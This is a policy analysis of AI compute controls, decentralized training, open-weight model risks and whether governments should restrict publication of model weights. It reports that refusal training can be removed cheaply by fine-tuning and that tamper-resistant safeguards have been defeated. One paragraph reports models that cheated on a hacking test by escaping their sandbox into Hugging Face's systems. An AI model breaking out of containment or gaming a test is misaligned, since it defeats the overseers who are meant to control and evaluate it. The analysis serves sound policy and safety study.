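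BIS's existing rules could come to cover more gaming cards as the cards get faster. The RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, so a successor a third faster would reach 4,800, the level at which sellers to China have to give notice. BIS wanted to avoid this. It exempted slower gaming cards so that the controls would not "increasingly control" such chips, and it asked the public how to narrow the controls further.

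### Should home computers be exempt?

Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting compute controls to industrial-scale hardware. Two of the dangers they list, threats to privacy and concentrated power, are especially serious for home computers. To check what a graphics card is doing, a government would need monitoring software on the machine that also holds the owner's letters, photographs and bank details. An office that could license or disable home graphics cards would decide who may run AI without depending on a company, and a government could use that office against journalists or opponents.

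They would also reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before anyone has done harm. Deepfakes can do terrible damage, but they seem a poor fit for such controls. The law can punish the person who makes one, while requiring a licence for every card would burden millions of people who will never make one.

The exemption for gaming cards is harder to defend when the danger is mass killing. Epoch AI's 2025 measurements suggested that within roughly a year of a leading model's release, a model about as good would fit on one gaming card. If a leading model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, monitoring data centres might delay misuse by only about a year. After that, one malicious person among 150 million card owners would be enough for an attack. Inspecting data centres while ignoring gaming cards would then seem odd, because the cards could soon run an equally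 dangerous model.

This argument is right about the danger, but it gives little reason to think that controlling the cards would work. A rule on sales wouldn't affect the cards people already own, and an RTX 3090 from 2020 can still run new models. A rule on use would need monitoring software on every home computer, and the most dangerous users would be the first to remove it. For now, the exemption seems justified on practical grounds as well as on principle. It need not be permanent, since Sastry and colleagues also recommend reviewing the list of controlled hardware from time to time.

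American proposals have mostly left out home computers. CSIS describes the draft Chip Security Act as explicitly excluding consumer hardware, but the draft covers everything in entry 3A090, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. In January 2024, CNAS proposed operating licences mainly for data-centre chips, adding that "some limited mechanisms" on consumer GPUs might be useful if those cards ever came under export control.

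### Chips that work alone but not in large groups

A middle course between banning a chip and selling it freely is to sell a version that can't join a large cluster. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical proposals of this kind and offered to exempt chips that used them.

BIS gave the example of a product containing up to 256 accelerators that have fast links to one another but can exchange no more than 1 GB per second with anything outside, in at least one direction. Each chip would hold a secret key in tamper-proof hardware and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the set. At 40% utilisation, 256 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3. The buyer could therefore train small and medium-sized models but, in theory, not a leading one.

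Researchers at RAND answered the request in January 2024 with a design they called a "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it as a pod, a group of chips that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with other chips. The paper also considers a looser version that replaces the permanent group with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips.

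The size of the pod matters because running a large model also takes several chips. Meta's Llama 3 405B needs 810 GB for its weights at 16 bits, while a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of about 128 chips. These could serve a chatbot efficiently, since questions and answers are short and pass easily through a slow connection. A physical switch could open the fast connection about once every 48 hours so that the owner can load a new model without a long wait.

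BIS apparently never created the exemption. That December, CNAS (2024) revived the general idea, recommending that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt exported chips with those features from new restrictions. But Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the pod to bring modest benefits at best, because newer training methods need much less communication between chips and a regulator would struggle to notice one job split among many pods.

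The design would also add little to a gaming card, which already lacks NVLink. Gaming cards in different computers communicate through PCIe and an ordinary network. Slowing PCIe would slow games too, because they load scenery through it, and the card can't distinguish between data from the owner's disk and data from someone else's card.

In 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find them, so NVIDIA sold cards that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed. Within weeks, NVIDIA released a test driver that accidentally disabled the limiter on the first of these cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of them. A limiter on AI training would be harder to defeat if it were built into the chip. But it would also be harder to design than the mining limiter, because it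 would have to block training without slowing the many games that now use the card's AI circuits to draw images.

### Replacing a data centre with gaming cards

If gaming cards stay uncontrolled, a developer who can't get accelerators might use a great many of them instead. With RTX 4090s, 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take:

10^26 ÷ (165 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 195,000 cards

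Price wouldn't rule out pooling gaming cards to train a powerful model. Buying 195,000 RTX 4090s at their launch price of $1,599 would cost about $310 million, less than the cost of 32,500 H100s. Supply might not rule it out either, since people probably own more than five times that many RTX 4090s.

If the developer put all the cards in one place, they would draw 88 MW at 450 watts each, before counting the computers around them and the cooling. That is more than twice the 41 MW that H100 servers would need for the same run. The site would be easier to find than the data centre it replaced, and the links between its cards would be much slower.

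So a developer who wanted to avoid attention would leave the cards in people's homes. Each owner would then pay for about 970 kWh of electricity over the 90 days, as much as a typical British household uses in four months. The bigger obstacle is the internet connection. When many computers train copies of one model, they have to combine what each has learned, and in ordinary training they do this after every step. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange means sending 140 GB. On a line that carries 100 million bits per second, this takes:

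140 × 10^9 bytes × 8 bits ÷ (100 × 10^6 bits per second) = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

In a data centre, a whole training step takes seconds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years, assuming a typical upload speed of 60 million bits per second.

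### Exchanging less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, removes most of this delay. Every participant starts with the same weights and trains alone for up to 500 steps on a separate share of the data. Each then sends the others only the change in its weights. The participants average these changes, apply the average to the starting weights, and begin the next round with identical models.

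Developers can also shrink each exchange by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. For the 70-billion-weight model on the same home line, the savings add up like this:

| Method | Data sent | Time per exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | every step |
| DiLoCo | 140 GB | 3.1 hours | every 500 steps |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 35 GB | 47 minutes | every 500 steps |
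| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 9 GB | 12 minutes | every 500 steps |

(The last row leaves out the labels that say which numbers the sender chose.)

Training is less efficient when the computers work separately for so long. Epoch AI reports that with eight participants instead of one, the loss is equivalent to having 1.5 times less compute. Naively extending that trend to 10,000 participants gives a sixfold loss, but nobody has tested the method near that scale.

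DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model in memory, a limit that better internet connections wouldn't remove. Training takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1,120 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB, enough for about 1.5 billion weights.

Developers can get round the memory limit by splitting the model into stages, so that each card holds only a few layers and passes its results to a card holding the next stage. The cards then have to exchange data constantly. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that a single handover in an 8.6-billion-weight model would involve 671 million bits, which takes more than three seconds over a connection that carries 200 million bits per second. They restrict the model so that the cards can send the same results using a hundredth of the data. Ten thousand cards could in principle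 train a model that none of them could hold alone, and no participant would ever have all the weights.

### What internet training has produced so far

The largest finished pooled run with published figures is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, its training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) let anyone with suitable hardware join and rewarded useful work through a blockchain. Software tested participants' changes and left out those that didn't improve the model. Participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so little time was wasted.

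Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6%, though it beat Covenant-72B on several other tests. Two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, scored only 32.7% and 24.2%, and random guessing gets about 25%. Internet training has improved a lot, but its best result in 2026 was roughly level with a good open-weight model from three years earlier.

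However, none of this used gaming cards. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200s, which are among the accelerators that BIS controls most tightly. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour and says that "almost no one can join". Cruz works for Macrocosmos, which has a rival method, but the point is fair.

The best test of pooled gaming cards is Pluralis-8B, a model that Avraham and colleagues trained with their Agora system in May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, about 60 at a time. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued, whereas in ordinary training a single failed chip can halt the whole run. The system processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster would have.

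The contributors don't look much like ordinary gamers, though. Only 55% of their machines had an RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest used workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer has, and a download speed of 703 million bits per second. Many of the machines were probably rented servers. Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages, which supplied 30% of the computing power, and kept four of its own machines on each of the other stages.

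Avraham and colleagues report that the model learned almost as well as one trained on a central cluster. But both models used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss of quality from compression. It also covered less than half of the run.

Orion-100B is larger than either model, with 100 billion weights in 16 stages. Cruz's company trained it on 48 separate A100s in five American data centres and stopped after two days because of the cost. By then, the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens. At that rate, it would take about ten years to process the two trillion used to train LLaMA-2. The run showed that developers can split a very large model over the internet, but it didn't produce a useful one.

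| Run | Weights | Total FLOP | Main hardware | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | 1/1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 135 B200s on average | 1/210 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 60 outside machines and 44 of the company's own | 1/3,200 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | 1/150,000 |

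At the pace of Pluralis-8B, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 350 years. Developers could add more machines, but a network of thousands would bring new problems. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (October 2026) still lists slow and unreliable connections, firewalls, incompatible software and mismatched GPUs as obstacles, even for institutions that want to train together.

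### How large could these networks get?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. The largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thought this unlikely because someone would have to gather an extraordinary amount of hardware.

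Epoch looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch concluded that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably wouldn't reach the frontier this decade.

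The results from 2026 support the cautious end of that range. Covenant-72B's training compute falls within the 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch had given for the largest earlier runs, so the twentyfold growth may have stalled. GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

More efficient training could narrow the gap even if the volunteer networks don't grow. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a Folding@home-sized run using the methods of late 2028 could achieve what takes about 7 × 10^26 FLOP today. Even after a sixfold loss from spreading the work over thousands of machines, it would be equivalent to more than 10^26 FLOP today. The volunteers would have to know the new methods, but a regulator shouldn't count on the gap lasting.

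Reinforcement learning may also suit scattered computers better than pretraining. Most of the work is generating attempts at tasks, and the machines that do it can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run in which over 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-weight model, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated its weights. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, they could move more of the work outside large data centres.

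### Who could hide a run this way?

Pooled gaming cards currently pose little threat to regulators' ability to track AI training. A network that recruits strangers has to advertise, and the recent runs did so openly. Pluralis published its run's progress on a public website, and every machine needed authorization from a central server to join. The server received 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses. A regulator could have learned about the run by reading the website or asking the company.

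A company with several medium-sized data centres could hide a run more easily. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate development from community projects. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the largest developers would like to spread a run over several counties or states because it is difficult to find five gigawatts of power in one place in the United States. Each of those sites would be enormous and easy to find, but smaller ones might not be.

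Under the November 2026 limit on rented chips, a Chinese company could apparently rent 7,000 H100s across ten unconnected data centres without a licence. These used to be a poor substitute for one cluster, but with a method like DiLoCo, each site could hold a complete copy of a very large model and exchange results with the others every few hundred steps. In 90 days the ten sites could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training across separate sites is less efficient, so this would be equivalent to roughly 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster, which is above the threshold Anthropic has recommended for large developers.

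The pods that BIS proposed in 2023 would have the same weakness. The limit in its example, 1 GB per second, is 16 times the download speed that Lidin and colleagues allowed each Covenant participant. BIS might treat ten sites that train one model as linked and require a licence after all, but it would first have to find out that they were working together. Each operator would see only a mid-sized customer, so BIS would have to compare customer records from all ten.

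## What happens to chip-based oversight once a model's weights are published?

A regulator who monitors chips can track a model most easily before its developer publishes the weights. Training uses thousands of connected chips for weeks or months. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them and run the model on a small fraction of that hardware, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

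### One model, from training to download

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a good example because the company has disclosed most of the figures. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The network contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them each time. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active weight per token, that comes to:

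6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, this would occupy about 3,150 H100s for 90 days, not counting the later stages of training. Training the largest closed models takes far more compute.

Running the model takes about two FLOP per active weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 10^14 FLOP. DeepSeek could have produced about 100 billion such answers with the computation it used for that training run.

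Memory is the bigger obstacle for someone who wants to run V4-Pro. The router may send the next token to any expert, so all 1.6 trillion weights have to be available. They take up 3.2 TB at 16 bits per weight, or 0.8 TB at 4 bits. DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and trained the model to tolerate the rounding, so the smaller figure is closer to what a user needs. Ten H100s could hold 0.8 TB but would have no memory left for the calculation, so in practice a user would use two servers with eight H100s each.

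Those 16 chips are about half a percent of the training cluster. Renting them costs $32 an hour, assuming $2 per chip per hour. They are far below the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Under that rule, a Chinese company could rent enough H100s abroad to run 47 copies of the model before an exporter needed a licence.

### Which models fit on a gaming card?

The largest open-weight models of 2026 don't fit on a gaming card. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in late October, according to The Next Web. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion weights, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026)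 describes a much smaller Japanese model with 32 billion.

| Model | File at 16 bits | File at 4 bits | H100s to hold the 4-bit file | RTX 5090s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.2 TB | 0.8 TB | 10 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 7 | 16 |
| K2-Horizon | 750 GB | 188 GB | 3 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 568 GB | 142 GB | 2 | 5 |
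| LLM-jp-4 (larger model) | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 | 1 |

These are minimums, and serving many people at once takes more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which introduced the model that K3.1 Pro builds on, recommends 64 or more accelerators. But Dell's Hugging Face page for K3 lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible. Eight B300s together have about 2.3 TB of memory, enough for the 1.4 TB file.

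Someone willing to wait could run the model on less hardware. K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits per weight. If a home computer had to read them all from a fast solid-state drive at 7 GB per second, each token would take more than seven seconds and a 1,000-token answer about two hours. Software can speed this up by keeping the most frequently used experts in memory, but the computer would still be poorly suited to running an agent that writes millions of tokens.

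A regulator keeps some oversight of the biggest open-weight models, because most users will rent servers or buy them from a company that keeps records. Oversight is weak for a single copy, since an order for 16 chips looks like thousands of other orders. It is stronger for large-scale use, since a thousand copies of V4-Pro at 16 H100s each would fill a data centre that a government could find. In China, American officials would lose even the sales record, because Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own Ascend chips.

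Even the training of a model that fits on one card may go unnoticed. The larger LLM-jp-4 model uses 3.8 billion weights per token and was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, which required about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Seventy-eight H100s could do that much computation in 90 days.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Governments and companies can use the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an open-weight equal to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted how many days open-weight models took to match scores a closed model had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier as an American alternative to Chinese models, was 177 days behind. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's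 Claude Opus 5.5, though Ergo cost a tenth as much to run.

| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A general index of many tests | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Attacks on computer systems | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The best open-weight model's score | 3 months |

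How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends a good deal on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that it came only 13th on Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, though it was the best open-weight model there. *K2-Horizon* found its model close to closed ones at using software tools but well behind on research-level physics problems.

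Carrying out cyberattacks is the best-studied dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short tasks and on simulated company networks, where the model must carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

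The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3, released a month later, also trailed. It completed one simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have got that performance from them.

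In July, AISI couldn't say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April. By December, one had come close. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight Kimi matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. The lag between closed and open-weight models has stayed roughly the same length, but the open-weight models now available are more dangerous than those of a year ago.

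Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* notes that the makers of Firefox publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. It reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. A criminal could run it on rented or private servers, and Z.ai would have no way of noticing.

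### Do safeguards survive release?

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and ban users, but it can't do any of this with a copy someone has downloaded. A downloaded copy keeps only the safeguards built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.

Anyone who can fine-tune the model can usually remove its refusals cheaply. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) did this to the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to Llama 3 on a single GPU. The 8-billion-weight version took one minute and the 70-billion-weight version took half an hour, which costs about a dollar at the rental price assumed above.

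Those models are old, but AISI reported no great improvement in 2026. It wrote that someone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, and that its testers hardly needed to do so. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this did little to slow the tests. Fine-tuning a model of that size takes servers, but only one person has to do it, because that person can upload the altered weights for everyone else.

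Training a model to stop refusing requests is much easier than giving it new abilities. Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier K3 with substantially more compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the score on the company's long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Chip controls still have some effect on that kind of training, but practically none on the half hour of fine-tuning that can remove refusals.

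In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to make safeguards that resist fine-tuning by simulating attacks during training. In each round, they fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model to restore the dangerous ability, then adjusted the original weights to make the same attack less effective. A second adjustment protected the model's ordinary skills. The safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

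*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) repeated the tests and got much worse results. Small changes to the attack, sometimes as minor as a different random seed, were enough to defeat safeguards that had looked durable. Claims of durability are generally hard to support because the defender has to resist every way of fine-tuning the model, including methods not yet invented, and can't fix the copies people already have once the weights are public.

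### Leaving dangerous topics out of the training data

A model may be harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary data and the others on data from which they had removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. To find this text, they flagged suspicious documents using a list of technical terms, then used a program to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

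The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted substantially, for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

This is the most encouraging result so far, but the attack was small in terms of compute:

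6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

An attacker could do that for less than $20 by running two H100s at 40% utilisation for about four and a half hours. (One H100 has too little memory for the job.) Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text is probably harder than paying for the chips. Still, the experiment can't show how well the models would resist an attacker who spent $20,000.

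O'Brien and colleagues also found that the model could use the missing information without further training if somebody put it into the prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering therefore helps most against a user who doesn't know what to look for.

Later work suggests that filtering training data may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. But even these models were small by current standards, and medicine is easier to separate from other subjects than hacking is. Removing everything useful for attacking software would also remove much of what a model needs to write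 and repair it well.

### Testing the worst case before release

Because a developer can't take back published weights, it can try to find out beforehand what the most capable attacker could do with them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion weights and runs on a single H100, and the smaller one fits on a consumer graphics card.

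*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the tests. OpenAI's researchers acted as a skilled, well-funded attacker and used the company's own reinforcement learning tools to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security puzzles that require breaking into a system.

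The altered model still did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. It did slightly better on some biology tests than existing open-weight models, but didn't add much to what an attacker could already download. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

This is a much stronger test than checking whether the unmodified model refuses. It covers the attack an outsider would actually make, at the last moment when the developer can still keep the weights private. Its weakness is that if each developer only has to show that a new model adds little to existing open-weight ones, many small additions could add up to a large one. The result also reflects the tools and attackers of 2025. Open-weight models are now much better than o3 at hacking, so a company that tested K3.1 Pro this way could no longer use o3 as a reassuring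 comparison.

### Closed models can spread too

Keeping a model's weights private makes it possible to monitor and withdraw the model, but only while nobody else has a copy. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to breaking into the servers.

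The size of the file helps defenders somewhat, because a large file takes longer to copy over a network. A thief could copy a 1.4 TB file in about three hours over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. If the company limited outgoing data to 10 million bits per second, the copy would take 13 days, and staff would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025. They don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold any model in the table if the weights are stored at 4 bits.

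A competitor can also imitate a closed model through distillation, which needs only the model's answers, not its weights. Developers also distil their own models, as DeepSeek did to combine several specialised versions of V4 into one. The dispute is about companies distilling a rival's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, and outsiders can't check its account records.

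Chip monitoring would be very unlikely to catch this kind of distillation. If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, training a model like V4-Pro on all of them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3,300 H100-hours. That is one two-thousandth of the compute used in V4-Pro's original training. The imitator still needs a strong model to start with, and copied answers pass on only some of the original model's abilities, so distillation helps a rival catch up but doesn't remove its need for chips. The company whose model is being copied has the best chance of noticing, because thousands of accounts are asking its model for training data.

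Theft by a government would be harder to track than theft by a criminal, who might publish the weights or sell them to enough people that the theft became known. An intelligence service would more likely keep the weights secret and run the model on chips it already owned, with the model's refusals removed and no company reading the requests.

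## Should governments restrict the publication of trained models?

A government that wants to keep a model away from some people has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Most of the companies and officials in this debate say they oppose a general ban on open-weight models. They disagree about the most capable ones, and about whether a government should be able to test a model first and stop its release.

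A narrow power to restrict publication seems justified for models that could help someone cause mass deaths, because nobody can undo a release. A broad ban would have major drawbacks, and it would achieve little as long as other countries allowed publication.

### What publication gives away

Publishing a model can undo much of what chip controls achieve. Suppose OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6 Astra. Training a model that large would take Huawei's whole Horinger site most of a year. A Chinese company that downloaded the weights could skip the training and would need only enough chips to run the model.

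American developers rarely publish their most capable models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI and Google release some models but keep their best ones private. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Chip controls leave Chinese companies short of hardware for serving customers, but publishing a model's weights lets American and other hosting companies run it on their own chips. Chan, an expert interviewed by the magazine, said this lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built.

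Once a model is published, its developer also can't withdraw it or see how people use it. An incident in July 2026 suggests why this could matter. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards switched off. To cheat on the test, the models broke out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks soon. OpenAI could shut down its own models, but if a criminal had been running a downloaded model on private servers, its developer couldn't have stopped it and probably wouldn't have known.

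### What open weights make possible

Hugging Face's investigation of the same attack is good evidence against restricting publication. The company first tried closed models, but it had to send them real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. The company used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what would usually take days. None of its sensitive data had to leave its machines.

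Hospitals and banks can benefit from the same privacy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out that they can adapt an open model without sending confidential records to anyone. The paper adds that scientists can study an open model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. One team that was simulating human behaviour, including abusive posts, needed a model without safety filters. But to find out where a model's biases came from, researchers also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep secret.

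Publishing trained models lets organisations with little money start from a model that was expensive to train. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 2 models, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would have cost about $6 million to train at early 2024 rental prices. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, in June 2026. Running a large model still costs money. At $2 per H100-hour, keeping one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro running on 16 H100s all year costs about $280,000. A ministry might afford that, but a village school would need a smaller model.

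Open weights have increased competition between model developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of the usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter passes requests to many companies' models, so its customers probably compare models more than most users do. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that competition between models does little to reduce the concentration of power among chipmakers.

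People who depend on a closed model can lose access to it because of a government decision. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department soon reversed its decision on Fable 5. Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model this way, which would protect a hospital in Brazil that depends on it but also a criminal who misuses it.

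### Measuring the risk that a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it enables beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models, web search or older software. Suppose 100 people attempt a crime and 10 succeed with existing tools. If 12 would succeed with the new model, publishing it adds two crimes, and a regulator should weigh those two against the benefits.

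The test has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to hackers who look for software flaws and to people who make sexual deepfakes.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the threat | Individuals, groups or states search for flaws automatically | Individuals or online groups target people they know and public figures |
| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already had free automated tools | Photoshop and face swaps; users of one bot made over 100,000 images |
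| 3. Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software had already spread |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful criminal use | Real cases, using models adapted to specific people |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, though hosts can remove models made for this purpose |
| 6. Uncertainties | Defenders may not keep their better access to tools | People will go on using the models already released |
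| Verdict in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Several had shown that a model could do something harmful but had not tested whether people could already do it another way.

The conclusion about deepfakes doesn't by itself justify banning the publication of image models. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop them from spreading. Banning new models also wouldn't remove Stable Diffusion from computers that already have it. A ban might still have some effect, since uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped after Black Forest Labs released Flux. But action against such add-ons, the sites that host them and the finished images would probably help victims more.

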